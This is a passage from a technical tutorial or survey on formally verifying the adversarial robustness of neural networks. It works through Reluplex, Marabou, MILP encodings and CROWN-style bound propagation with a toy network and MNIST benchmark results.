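For UNSAT, suppose an adversarial image does exist, and follow its values through the search. They satisfy the equations after every pivot. They satisfy each tightened limit, since it follows from equations and limits that they already satisfied. At a split, the image's value of b is at least 0 or at most 0, so at least one of the two copies still contains the image. That copy can't end in a contradiction, because the image's values would have to violate something they satisfy. So some case always survives, and Reluplex can't return UNSAT. ∎

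This makes Reluplex sound. To be complete, it must also stop, but repairs alone don't guarantee that, because fixing one pair can break another, and fixing that one can break the first again. The cap on repairs prevents endless loops because a pair that reaches it forces a split, and no branch can split on the same pair twice. In the worst case, splitting fixes every ReLU as active or inactive. This leaves a purely linear problem, which simplex always finishes if it chooses its pivots by a suitable rule.

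This proof does not cover Katz and colleagues' own program, because it uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The program measures the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and recomputes its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. They say this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

### Max, absolute value and L1 distance

The first Reluplex program accepted ReLUs and linear constraints only. Carlini and colleagues extended its reach without touching the code, using two identities:

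max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y

|x| = max(x, −x) = ReLU(2x) − x

For x = −3, the second identity gives ReLU(−6) + 3 = 3. The first identity covers max-pooling layers, which are common in image classifiers and keep only the largest value in each window. Encoding a window of four values takes three ReLUs.

L1 distance needs the second identity. An L-infinity ball adds no ReLUs, but L1 distance takes one absolute value, and so one ReLU, per pixel. On MNIST, that adds 784 ReLUs to a network with fewer than 100. The ones for black pixels should add little difficulty, since a black pixel can only get lighter, so its change is never negative and its ReLU is stable from the start. Even so, in the 90-query experiment that Carlini and colleagues ran with Reluplex, the L1 searches typically took longer than the L-infinity searches. They also started from larger distances, so the binary search needed more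 rounds.

### Marabou and the sum of infeasibilities

Katz and colleagues replaced Reluplex with Marabou in 2019 and released Marabou 2.0 in 2024. Marabou still searches over cases, but it computes bounds in a separate step between splits. It also handles many more kinds of unit, including max-pooling and smooth functions such as the sigmoid, and can produce a proof certificate for an UNSAT verdict.

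Repairing one pair at a time ignores the effect on the others, and in the toy run most of the moves broke something else. In 2022, Haoze Wu and colleagues introduced a search that measures the total error across all pairs, and it is now part of Marabou 2.0. Linear constraints keep f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b. The error of a pair is then min(f, f − b), which is zero exactly when f = max(0, b). The total over all pairs is called the sum of infeasibilities. If the solver can bring this sum to zero, it has a witness.

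The min makes this sum hard to minimise directly, so the solver guesses whether each unit is on or off and replaces the unit's term with f − b if on or f if off. The total is now linear, and a linear-programming solver can minimise it over all the variables at once. If the minimum is above zero, the search changes some of the guesses at random, favouring changes that lower the total. After too many unsuccessful changes, it splits on a unit.

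In the fifth row of the toy run, the errors were 0.12 and 0.08. If the solver assumes that both units are on, it minimises (f₁ − b₁) + (f₂ − b₂) and reaches zero in one step. A positive minimum would not show whether other assumptions are feasible, so UNSAT verdicts still depend on bounds and splits.

### Cutting a convolutional network down

In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer, and all units share the same weights. Marabou has to encode each unit separately. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) presents CNN-ABS, a tool that first tries to solve the query on a smaller network.

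CNN-ABS picks a layer deep in the convolutional part and computes bounds on the value of each unit in it. It then cuts the units' incoming connections and treats them as inputs that can take any value within those bounds. It also removes earlier units that no longer influence the logits. The reduced network allows every behavior of the original and more, so if no input to the reduced network satisfies the query, none does in the original.

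In the toy network at ε = 0.12, cutting both hidden units off from the pixels leaves h₁ free between 0 and 0.44 and h₂ free between 0 and 0.24. B still can't match C, because that requires h₂ ≥ 0.3, so the query is still UNSAT. For the pairwise query at ε = 0.09, however, the solver can return a spurious witness with h₁ = 0.02 and h₂ = 0.18, a combination that no single image produces. CNN-ABS detects such a witness by running its pixels through the original network, then reconnects some units and tries again. Here it has to reconnect both, which restores the original network. Because CNN-ABS can always do this if necessary, it is sound and complete if the underlying solver is.

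Ostrovsky and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on MNIST, with 2,719 to 4,636 units and accuracies between 86.6% and 96.2%. For each image, they targeted the label with the second-highest logit and used the pairwise condition, so each image needs one query instead of nine. The runner-up is a natural guess at the easiest target, but another label's logit may rise faster as the pixels change, so an UNSAT result doesn't rule out the other eight labels. The queries also test whether a 7 can become a 3 only if the network already ranks 3 second for that image.

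The evaluation of CNN-ABS used 900 queries, with ε set to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and a limit of one hour per query. CNN-ABS, which uses Marabou as its underlying solver, solved 1.13 times as many queries as Marabou alone. On the queries that both solved, it took 15.7% less time on average. All of its advantage was on UNSAT queries, where it proved 61 on which Marabou ran out of time. On SAT queries, it often had to return to the full network. About a third of the 900 queries were solved by neither program, even at these small values of ε.

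CNN-ABS reconnects units in order of importance. Ostrovsky and colleagues tested five ways of ranking the units against a random order. The choice of order made little difference, and most UNSAT proofs needed few reconnections anyway.

### Learning from failed combinations

When Reluplex undoes several splits after a contradiction, it skips work in one part of the search, but the same contradiction can recur elsewhere. Modern SAT solvers avoid this with conflict-driven clause learning. They identify the few choices that caused the contradiction and add a rule, called a clause, that forbids that combination everywhere. If the settings of two units conflict, the new clause eliminates a quarter of all 2ⁿ patterns.

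NeuralSAT, by Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, applies this method to neural networks. Each choice sets a unit on or off. Instead of using simplex with repairs, its theory solver approximates the network's possible outputs under the current settings and reports a conflict if the approximation excludes the unwanted outcome. In the pairwise toy query at ε = 0.09, for example, switching the second unit off makes B zero while A is at least 0.02. From this conflict, the solver learns the clause "the second unit is on".

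In Kaulen and colleagues' 2025 contest, NeuralSAT placed second of seven tools, which did not include Marabou. NeuralSAT's team says it needs no tuning for particular benchmarks. The ranking can't show how much clause learning contributed to the result, because NeuralSAT also uses a graphics processor and a commercial linear-programming solver.

### Bounds on several units at once

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, revisited the bounds that Marabou computes before it starts to search. Marabou normally bounds each unit separately. At ε = 0.12 in the toy network, f₁ can reach 0.44 and f₂ can reach 0.24, so separate limits allow a sum of up to 0.68. Linear constraints that tie each output to its own input still allow 0.56. The true maximum is 0.44, because the sum is 2x₁ − 1 when both units are on, which is at most 0.44, and it can't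 be higher in the other cases. Adding the constraint f₁ + f₂ ≤ 0.44 therefore excludes combinations that no limit on a single unit can exclude.

Such constraints take a lot of computation for a whole network, so Shmuel and Katz compute them for only two or three units in one layer. They choose the units by a score that estimates how much each one loosens the bounds on the output. They compute the constraints once, before the first split, in at most ten rounds. Marabou then continues with its usual bounds.

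They tested this on 344 queries about six MNIST networks, with a limit of just under four hours per query:

| Bounds before the search | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| Marabou's usual bounds | 202 |
| Joint bounds for nearly all units | 94 |
| Joint bounds for a few units chosen at random | 273 |
| Joint bounds for a few units chosen by score | 301 |

Most of the gain thus came from having a few joint bounds at all, and a smaller part from choosing the units well. The improvement was also uneven. On one network with eight layers of 100 units, the number solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100, while on another it stayed at 18 out of 36. Easy queries often took longer than before because the time spent computing joint bounds was wasted.

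Three of the six networks use only leaky ReLUs, which pass on a fraction of a negative input where an ordinary ReLU outputs zero, and the others mix several kinds of unit. Shmuel and Katz define robustness as a limit on how far the outputs move, without naming a target label. For four of the networks, they used a single picture, the 7 that comes first in the MNIST test set. Four values of ε gave 36 queries per network, which would fit one query for each of the nine wrong labels at each ε, though they don't say they built the queries this way. They compared their method only with other settings of Marabou and left a comparison with β-CROWN, one of the methods behind the 2025 contest's winner, for future work.

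## How does mixed-integer programming decide it?

Reluplex and Marabou treat each ReLU as a choice between two cases. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) represents that choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. The query then becomes a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Businesses solve such problems for scheduling and logistics, so strong general-purpose solvers, such as the commercial program Gurobi, already existed. Several groups tried them on neural networks around 2017. Tjeng and colleagues were the first to settle every image in the MNIST test set for a given network and ε, using a program called MIPVerify.

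### One ReLU as four inequalities

Let x be the input to one ReLU (not a pixel, for the moment) and y = max(x, 0) its output. Suppose that x lies between l and u for every allowed image, with l below zero and u above it. A maximum is at least as large as both of its arguments, so two inequalities always hold:

y ≥ x and y ≥ 0.

These still allow y to be too large. The upper limit on y depends on the case. It is y ≤ x when the unit is on (a = 1) and y ≤ 0 when the unit is off (a = 0). Each limit has to stop mattering in the other case, so each one gets some slack that a turns on or off. When the unit is off, y is 0 and x can be as low as l, so the limit y ≤ x needs a slack of −l. When the unit is on, y can be as high as u, so the limit y ≤ 0 needs a slack of u. This gives

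y ≤ x − l(1 − a) and y ≤ u·a.

Now check both values of a.

- If a = 0, then y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0 force y = 0. The inequality y ≥ x then requires x ≤ 0, and the remaining one, 0 ≤ x − l, always holds.
- If a = 1, then y ≤ x and y ≥ x force y = x. The inequality y ≥ 0 then requires x ≥ 0, and the remaining one, y ≤ u, always holds.

So every solution has y = max(x, 0). In the other direction, every x between l and u has a solution, with a = 1 for positive x, a = 0 for negative x, and either value at zero. ∎

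*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) explains that this equivalence depends on l and u being valid. If u is too low, the constraint y ≤ u·a removes real images from the model, and the solver may return UNSAT even though an adversarial image exists. Setting u too high keeps the model correct but makes it take longer to solve.

The model encodes a stable unit as a single equation, y = x if l ≥ 0 and y = 0 if u ≤ 0. Neither equation has a binary variable, so the solver never has to branch on that unit.

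### Why loose bounds cost time

A MILP solver starts by letting each a take any value from 0 to 1. This relaxation is an ordinary linear program, which is quick to solve. If it has no solution, neither does the original problem, and the verdict is UNSAT. If it has a solution in which every a is whole, that solution is a witness. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional a, makes one copy of the problem with a = 0 and another with a = 1, and treats each copy the same way. This procedure is called branch and bound, and each linear program in it is a node of the search.

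The amount of branching depends on how much the relaxation lets through. For a given x, the limit u·a rises with a, while x − l(1 − a) falls. The output y can be largest where the two meet, at a = (x − l)/(u − l), which gives

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Together with y ≥ x and y ≥ 0, this describes a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along its two lower edges. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to −ul/(u − l), which is 0.08 for l = −0.16 and u = 0.16, and 0.5 for l = −1 and u = 1. This excess also loosens the bounds of the next layer.

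### The toy network at ε = 0.08

In the two-pixel network from earlier, ε = 0.08 lets x₁ range from 0.52 to 0.68 and x₂ from 0.32 to 0.48. The input to the first hidden unit, x₁ − x₂, stays between 0.04 and 0.36, so this unit is always on. The input to the second, b₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, ranges from −0.16 to 0.16. The model for target B therefore has one binary variable:

- h₁ = x₁ − x₂
- b₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1
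- h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ b₂
- h₂ ≤ 0.16a and h₂ ≤ b₂ + 0.16(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1
- h₂ ≥ h₁ (B scores at least as high as A)
- h₂ ≥ 0.5·h₂ + 0.15 (B scores at least as high as C)

The last line simplifies to h₂ ≥ 0.3, but h₂ can't exceed 0.16 even if a is allowed to be a fraction. The relaxation therefore has no solution, which proves the winning query UNSAT without branching.

If the bounds had come from the full range of pixel values, they would have been l = −1 and u = 1. The relaxation would then allow h₂ = 0.3 at the image (0.52, 0.48), and the solver would have to try both values of a to reach the same verdict.

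The pairwise query leaves out the last line, and the solver has to branch even with the tight bounds. At (0.52, 0.48), the network's true logits are 0.04 for A and 0 for B, but the relaxation allows a = 0.5, which lets B rise to 0.08. The solver therefore checks a = 0 and a = 1 separately. With a = 0, B is 0 and A is at least 0.04. With a = 1, B − A equals 2x₂ − 1, which is at most −0.04. B stays below A in both cases, so the solver returns UNSAT after three linear programs.

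Solvers can sometimes avoid a split by adding a cutting plane, an inequality that every whole-number solution satisfies but some fractional ones violate. One such cut here is h₂ ≤ x₁ − 0.52, which holds for every allowed image because x₂ is at most 0.48 and x₁ is at least 0.52. With it, B − A is at most x₂ − 0.52, which is again at most −0.04, so the relaxation alone settles the pairwise query. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the triangle is the tightest possible description of a ReLU if only l and u are known. The cut can tighten it because it also uses the limits on the individual values summed to form the ReLU's input.

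### Computing bounds only where they help

MIPVerify has three ways to compute the limits l and u, which have been taken as given so far. The fastest, interval arithmetic, adds up the worst cases allowed by the previous layer's limits. For the lowest possible sum, it multiplies each positive weight by its input's lower limit and each negative weight by its input's upper limit. This is exact in the first layer, where every pixel can change independently. In later layers the limits are wider than necessary, because they combine extreme values that no single image produces. A slower method maximises and minimises the unit's input over the relaxed model of all earlier layers, which takes two linear programs per unit. The slowest keeps the binary variables and solves two MILPs per unit.

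For B − A in the toy network at ε = 0.08, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 0.12 (0.16 − 0.04), the linear program gives 0.04, and the MILP gives the true maximum, −0.04.

Tighter bounds speed up the final search but take longer to compute. Tjeng and colleagues noticed that beyond a certain point, tightening a bound no longer changes the model. For example, once interval arithmetic shows that a unit's input is never positive, the model contains y = 0, however far below zero the input stays. Their procedure, progressive bounds tightening, therefore runs interval arithmetic first and stops if that proves the unit stable. It solves linear programs only for the remaining units, first for the upper bound and then, if the unit might still be on, for the lower bound.

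The tutorial for MIPVerify shows the trade-off on the 7 that comes first in the MNIST test set. The task is to find the closest image that a small network, whose model has 60 binary variables, labels 9:

| Method for computing bounds | Total time | Time in the final search | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 52 s | 52 s | 3,276 |
| Linear programs | 44 s | 43 s | 2,020 |
| MILPs | 360 s | 59 s | 2,616 |

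Spending five extra minutes on the bounds didn't shorten the search. These are single runs on one image, so the small gap between the first two rows may not mean much.

The log from the second run also shows how the solver finds the minimum distance. The solver tracks the distance of the closest adversarial image found so far and a lower limit on the distance of any adversarial image. After 10 seconds, these were 0.205 and 0. After 34 seconds, the solver had found the closest image, at 0.046, but the lower limit was still 0.025, and it spent the last nine seconds raising the limit to that distance. If a user stops the search early, the minimum still lies between the two values.

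Checking a ball of fixed radius can be much quicker. With ε = 0.03, MIPVerify proved in 0.6 seconds that no allowed image gets the label 9.

The same model can handle other distances. For L1, Carlini and colleagues gave Reluplex an extra ReLU per pixel. Tjeng and colleagues give each pixel a continuous variable that must be at least the size of the pixel's change. Minimising the sum of these variables makes each one equal to that size, so L1 needs no extra binary variables. L2 makes the objective quadratic. In the tutorial, the search for the 9 took 815 seconds with L2 and 56 seconds with L1.

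### Labels that cannot win

With a fixed target, misclassification means that the target's logit exceeds the other nine, which can be written as nine linear inequalities. Untargeted robustness depends on the highest of the nine wrong logits, and encoding that maximum takes an additional binary variable for each wrong label, exactly one of which must be 1. Tjeng and colleagues reduce the number of these variables by comparing bounds on the logits. If the upper bound on one label's logit is below the lower bound on another's, the first label's logit can't be the highest anywhere in the ball, so the model can leave that label out.

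The same comparison can answer a targeted question before any search. At ε = 0.07 in the toy network, B is at most 0.14 and C is at least 0.15, so the network never predicts B. At ε = 0.08, B can reach 0.16 and the two ranges overlap, so the solver needs the model above.

### What each improvement is worth

Tjeng and colleagues removed one improvement at a time and measured the effect on a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. Times are averages per image:

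| Version | Computing bounds | Final search | Total | Mean nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All improvements | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs from the start | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds for all valid images, not just the ball | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| Same size for l and u | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

Skipping interval arithmetic roughly doubles the time but leaves the search almost unchanged, as we would expect if the linear programs that interval arithmetic avoids were redundant.

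In the third version, the program computes bounds that hold for every valid image and reuses them for the whole test set, so it spends less time on bounds per image. The table leaves out the hour this one-time computation took. But far fewer ReLUs are stable over all valid images than in a small ball around one 7, and the search takes 700 times as long.

The last version replaces l and u by −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, as three earlier MILP verifiers did. This loosens the triangle most when l and u differ greatly in size. If a unit's input lies between −0.1 and 2, the triangle allows an output of at most 0.095 when the input is 0. Widening the range to between −2 and 2 raises that to 1. Nearly all of the extra time went into computing bounds, which requires solving linear programs over the looser model.

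None of the four earlier MILP verifiers had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues used these versions as stand-ins. Their estimate that MIPVerify is several orders of magnitude faster than the older tools is therefore an inference from one network. They did compare MIPVerify directly with Reluplex's published times for finding minimum distortions, and it was 100 to 1,000 times faster.

### Exact error rates on MNIST

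The adversarial error of a network is the share of test images that it mislabels, either unaltered or after some allowed change. An attack gives a lower limit on this share, and proofs give an upper limit. For the convolutional network in the ablation, PGD had found errors on 4.11% of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1, and the best earlier proofs gave an upper limit of 5.82%. That left 171 images undecided. MIPVerify found adversarial examples for 27 of them and proved that the other 144 have none, so the adversarial error is 4.38%, exact up to the solver's small numerical tolerances. The full run took about ten hours on eight processor cores.

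The results for five networks at ε = 0.1, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, were less uniform:

| Network | Training | PGD | Adversarial error | Images left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | for proofs (linear) | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0 |
| Large convolutional | for proofs (linear) | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 1 |
| Small convolutional | on PGD examples | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 300 |
| Two layers of 200 units | on PGD examples | 9.03% | 9.74% | 0 |
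| One layer of 500 units | for proofs (semidefinite) | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 1,645 |

Training "for proofs" means minimising a guaranteed upper limit on the network's worst-case loss, which the trainers here computed from a linear or semidefinite relaxation. The semidefinite verifier that came with the last network had already found proofs for 372 of the images on which MIPVerify ran out of time. Using both verifiers would still leave 1,273 images unresolved, about an eighth of the test set. So a complete method with a time limit doesn't always beat an incomplete one, particularly on a network trained to suit the incomplete one.

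PGD missed more adversarial examples when the ball was larger. Tjeng and colleagues also tested small convolutional networks trained to withstand larger changes. At ε = 0.4, PGD succeeded on 39.22% of images, while the exact figure was 48.98%, a difference of 976 images. PGD mostly missed images whose closest adversarial example was near the edge of the ball. Tjeng and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples nearly all lie just inside the edge, so that it looks robust to PGD but isn't.

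All these figures are for untargeted errors, so the share of 7s that can be misread as a 3 may be lower.

The choice of solver also affects the runtime and the bounds on the error. On the first network in the table, the open-source solver Cbc took 19 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 for Gurobi, and bounded the error between 4.30% and 4.82%. GLPK, also open-source, took 36 seconds and bounded it between 3.50% and 7.30%, a wider range than PGD and the earlier proofs had already given.

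### Why one network took 39 times as long as its twin

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, and differ only in how they were trained. One took 3.52 seconds per image and the other 135.74. Tjeng and colleagues counted how many ReLUs MIPVerify could not prove stable and how many labels it could eliminate:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels eliminated | Mean time |
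|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, for proofs | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.52 s |
| Small convolutional, on PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.74 s |
| Large convolutional, for proofs | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.33 s |
| Two layers of 200 units | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.69 s |
| One layer of 500 units | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.43 s |

The slower of the two matching networks has 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs and more than twice as many wrong labels that remain possible. The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of verification time, since the network with 500 took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064.

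The two causes are hard to separate with only five networks. The large convolutional network and the 500-unit network have about the same number of unstable ReLUs, so the labels may explain why the 500-unit network is slower. But the two networks also differ in depth and training.

The work varies widely from image to image, which the averages don't show. Even on the slower twin, at least half of the images needed no search, but 5% needed more than 3,500 nodes. The 300 images that hit the time limit account for 36 seconds of the 135.74-second average.

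Training affects these numbers because a network that keeps its labels fixed throughout each ball tends to keep most of its ReLUs fixed there too. Pruning the network after training can also help. In the network with 500 units, many weights were close to zero. Setting the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second's to zero raised the ordinary test error only from 4.18% to 4.22%, and reduced the share of images left open from 16.5% to 3.2%. However, proofs about the pruned network don't apply to the original.

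### MILP inside larger verifiers

A full MILP soon becomes slow on networks that were not trained with verification in mind. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) tested one on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 units, using the first 100 test images and ε = 0.026. Attacks failed on 90 of the images. The MILP proved 40 of those robust, at an average of 6,100 seconds per image. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which works mainly by bound propagation, also proved 40, at an average of about 1,000 seconds.

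Liao and colleagues combine the two methods by running α,β-CROWN for ten seconds and passing the undecided images to a series of small MILPs. Each MILP computes bounds for a single unit. It keeps only a few ReLUs exact, at least 48 for units in the second layer and as few as 6 for the fifth, and relaxes the rest. This left 13 images undecided instead of 50 and took 46 seconds per image on average. An earlier combination, which used full MILPs for some of the bounds, also left 13 undecided but took twice as long.

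To choose which ReLUs to keep exact, Liao and colleagues solve the relaxation once and check where its unit outputs differ from the real network's. In the pairwise toy query at ε = 0.08, the relaxation's best solution has h₂ = 0.08 where the true output is 0, while h₁ is correct. The second unit therefore gets a score of 0.08 and the first gets 0. Making the second unit exact lowers the limit on B − A from 0.04 to −0.04, a drop of 0.08 that matches its score. The score can overestimate the benefit of making a unit exact but never underestimates it, so a unit with a score of 0 can safely stay relaxed.

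Recent contest entries use MILP in a similar supporting role. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, again α,β-CROWN, uses a MILP for smaller networks, taking l and u from its own bound propagation. The runner-up, vibecheck, includes MILP solving among several methods, and Bright, in seventh place, can pass individual subproblems to a MILP solver. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) finds that the leading tools no longer rely on a MILP alone and that all the top performers combine fast bound propagation with branch and bound.

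A MILP solver can also supply cutting planes to another verifier. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) noticed that solvers like Gurobi sometimes settled instances without branching when the fastest verifiers ran out of time. They attributed this to cutting planes, so they turned off branching in a MILP solver and had it generate cuts on the CPU for a verifier that was branching on a GPU at the same time. On a benchmark from the 2021 contest, the combination proved twice as many instances as that year's winner. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) reports that on larger networks the MILP solver may find no useful cuts before the time limit, and describes a way to derive cuts from the verifier's own branching instead.

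## How do bound propagation and branching decide it?

A MILP solver spends most of its time on linear programs. Bound propagation replaces them with a pass of plain arithmetic through the network. The pass yields a lower bound on the margin, which is the true label's logit minus the target's. If the bound is positive, the target's logit is below the true label's everywhere in the ball, so the query is UNSAT. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem into cases, as a MILP solver does, and computes a new bound for each case. The contest winner α,β-CROWN mainly works this way.

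### From intervals to lines

Interval arithmetic, which MIPVerify uses as its first pass, gives the crudest bounds. In the toy network at ε = 0.08, it gives a lower bound of 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12 on the margin A − B. This bound is too low because it combines the lowest value of A, which occurs at x₁ = 0.52, with the highest value of B, which occurs at x₁ = 0.68.

Linear bounds avoid much of this error by keeping the pixels in the formula until the end. Huan Zhang and colleagues published the idea as CROWN in 2018, and Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published it as DeepPoly in 2019. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, treat the two as one method. For an unstable ReLU with output h, whose input b lies between l and u, it uses one line below and one above:

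αb ≤ h ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle in the MILP relaxation. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, because h is at least 0 and at least b, and so at least any mixture of the two. The verifier then works backwards from the margin:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable output by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. Either replacement can only lower the expression.
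3. Write each ReLU's input in terms of the previous layer's outputs, collect terms, and repeat until only pixels remain.
4. Take the lowest value over the ball. For an expression a·x + c around an original image x̂, that is a·x̂ − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …) + c. A pixel whose range stops at 0 or 1 uses the middle and half-width of its own range instead.

The limits l and u of each hidden unit come from the same procedure, with the unit's input in place of the margin.

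In the toy network, the first hidden unit is always on, so h₁ = x₁ − x₂. The second has l = −0.16 and u = 0.16, and its weight in A − B is −1, so it gets its upper line, 0.5b₂ + 0.08. This gives

A − B ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.08 = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.42.

The expression is 0.12 at the original image and can fall by at most 0.08 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.16, so the margin is at least −0.04.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, measured the gain on three MNIST networks with two hidden layers each. Their verifier, Neurify, uses linear bounds with parallel upper and lower lines. These bounds reduced the range of possible outputs, averaged over 100 images and five ball sizes, from 112 to 52 on the smallest network and from 1,271 to 624 on the largest. Both methods give much wider ranges on the largest network because errors in early layers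 grow as they pass through later ones.

### A negative bound and a split

A negative lower bound on A − B does not determine whether B can overtake A. At ε = 0.08 the bound is −0.04, but the true minimum is +0.04, so B can't match A. At ε = 0.12 the best linear bound is −0.14, and B can overtake A. The verifier can test the image at which the bound reaches its minimum. At ε = 0.08 that image is (0.52, 0.48), but the network gives it A = 0.04 and B = 0, so it is not a witness.

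All of the error comes from the line that replaced h₂, so the verifier splits on that unit, as the MILP solver did. The margin is x₁ − x₂ if h₂ is off and 1 − 2x₂ if it is on. Both are at least 0.04, so the pairwise query for B is UNSAT. The same calculations work for any ε up to 0.10:

| Method | Lower bound on A − B | At ε = 0.08 | Gives a proof for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.2 − 4ε | −0.12 | ε below 0.050 |
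| Linear bounds | 0.2 − 3ε | −0.04 | ε below 0.067 |
| Linear bounds, split on h₂ | 0.2 − 2ε | +0.04 | ε below 0.100 |

The last row is exact, since B can tie with A at ε = 0.10.

In a larger network, one split is rarely enough, so the verifier keeps splitting the cases whose bounds aren't positive. If it runs out of time, the lowest bound among all the cases is still a valid lower bound on the margin, though it may be too low to prove anything.

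### Choosing the slope of the lower line

The margin A − B never used the lower line, because h₂ had a negative weight. The slope α does matter for a different image, (0.52, 0.44), where the logits are A = 0.08, B = 0 and C = 0.15, and the question is whether A can match C at ε = 0.03. The margin is now C − A = 0.5h₂ + 0.15 − h₁. The first unit is always on, and the input of the second, b₂, lies between −0.10 and 0.02. With h₂ replaced by αb₂, the lowest value in the ball is 0.01 − 0.02α. This is −0.01 at α = 1, which proves nothing, but +0.01 at α = 0, which proves without any split that A cannot match C.

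CROWN sets each slope by a fixed rule, usually 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 otherwise. In a deep network the best slope also depends on how later layers use the unit, so α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes together by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any step without risking a false proof. Some queries still need splits, because the slopes can't change the upper lines.

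### Making a split count

Suppose a verifier starts the last query with slope 1, gets a bound of −0.01 and splits on h₂. The off case has a bound of +0.01, which proves the property there. In the on case, h₂ equals b₂ and the margin becomes −0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.35. Its lowest value in the ball is −0.01, at (0.55, 0.41). That image is not in the on case, because b₂ is −0.04 there, but plain CROWN still includes it because it does not enforce the condition b₂ ≥ 0. No unstable unit is left to split, so the verifier cannot prove the property even though it holds.

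A linear program would include the condition as a constraint. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to include it in bound propagation. The method gives each split a multiplier β ≥ 0 and subtracts β·b₂ from the margin in the on case, or adds it in the off case. For every image in the case, this lowers the expression or leaves it unchanged, so the expression's minimum over the ball is still a valid lower bound on the margin for those images. For images outside the case, the term raises the expression, so they no longer lower the bound.

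For one hidden layer, the bound is

max over β ≥ 0 of { min over x in the ball of (wᵀD + βᵀS) z(x) + constant }.

Here z(x) is the vector of ReLU inputs, w is the vector of the margin's weights on the ReLU outputs, and D is the diagonal matrix of the chosen lines' slopes. S is also diagonal, with −1 for a unit split to on, +1 for a unit split to off, and 0 for an unsplit unit. In a deeper network, the substitution continues backwards, and each layer adds its own multipliers.

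In the example the expression is

−(x₁ − x₂) + (0.5 − β)(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.15.

With β = 0 its minimum is −0.01, as before. With β = 1.5 the x₂ terms cancel, leaving 1.15 − 2x₁. This is at least 0.05, so the on case is finished too. Any β between 0.25 and 4 would work.

The best β gives the same bound as a linear program with the split conditions if both use the same limits on the hidden units. β-CROWN can give a tighter bound by optimising those limits too. If a case contains no image, raising the multipliers in β can push the bound up indefinitely, so the verifier discards the case. A verifier that can't detect empty cases may be incomplete, because it may end with some that it can neither prove nor split.

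### Why these methods suit graphics processors

Simplex pivots run one after another because each depends on the last. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) does in parallel. The cases of a search also share the network's weights and differ only in their splits, limits, slopes and multipliers, so a GPU can compute bounds for hundreds or thousands of cases in one batch. Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN with branching was up to 1,000 times faster than branching with linear programs on a common benchmark of small colour photographs. The program α,β-CROWN builds on this work and later additions.

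Branching can also split the input instead of the ReLUs, by cutting the range of one input in half. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) recommends this approach for control problems, where repeated cuts soon make every region small. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and halving each range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ regions. ReluVal, an earlier tool from the Neurify group that halves input ranges, always timed out on the group's MNIST networks once the ball reached five grey levels.

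### Using what finished cases show

Suppose the verifier has finished a case with unit 1 on, unit 2 off and unit 3 on. It can rule out that combination in the rest of the search with the inequality

a₁ − a₂ + a₃ ≤ 1,

where each a is the MILP variable that is 1 for on and 0 for off. The forbidden combination gives 2, and every other gives at most 1. NeuralSAT's learned clauses have the same logical content. As an inequality, though, the rule also constrains fractional values of a, so it can tighten a bound before the verifier has split on any of the three units. The combination may still occur in real images, but the finished case showed that none of them is a counterexample.

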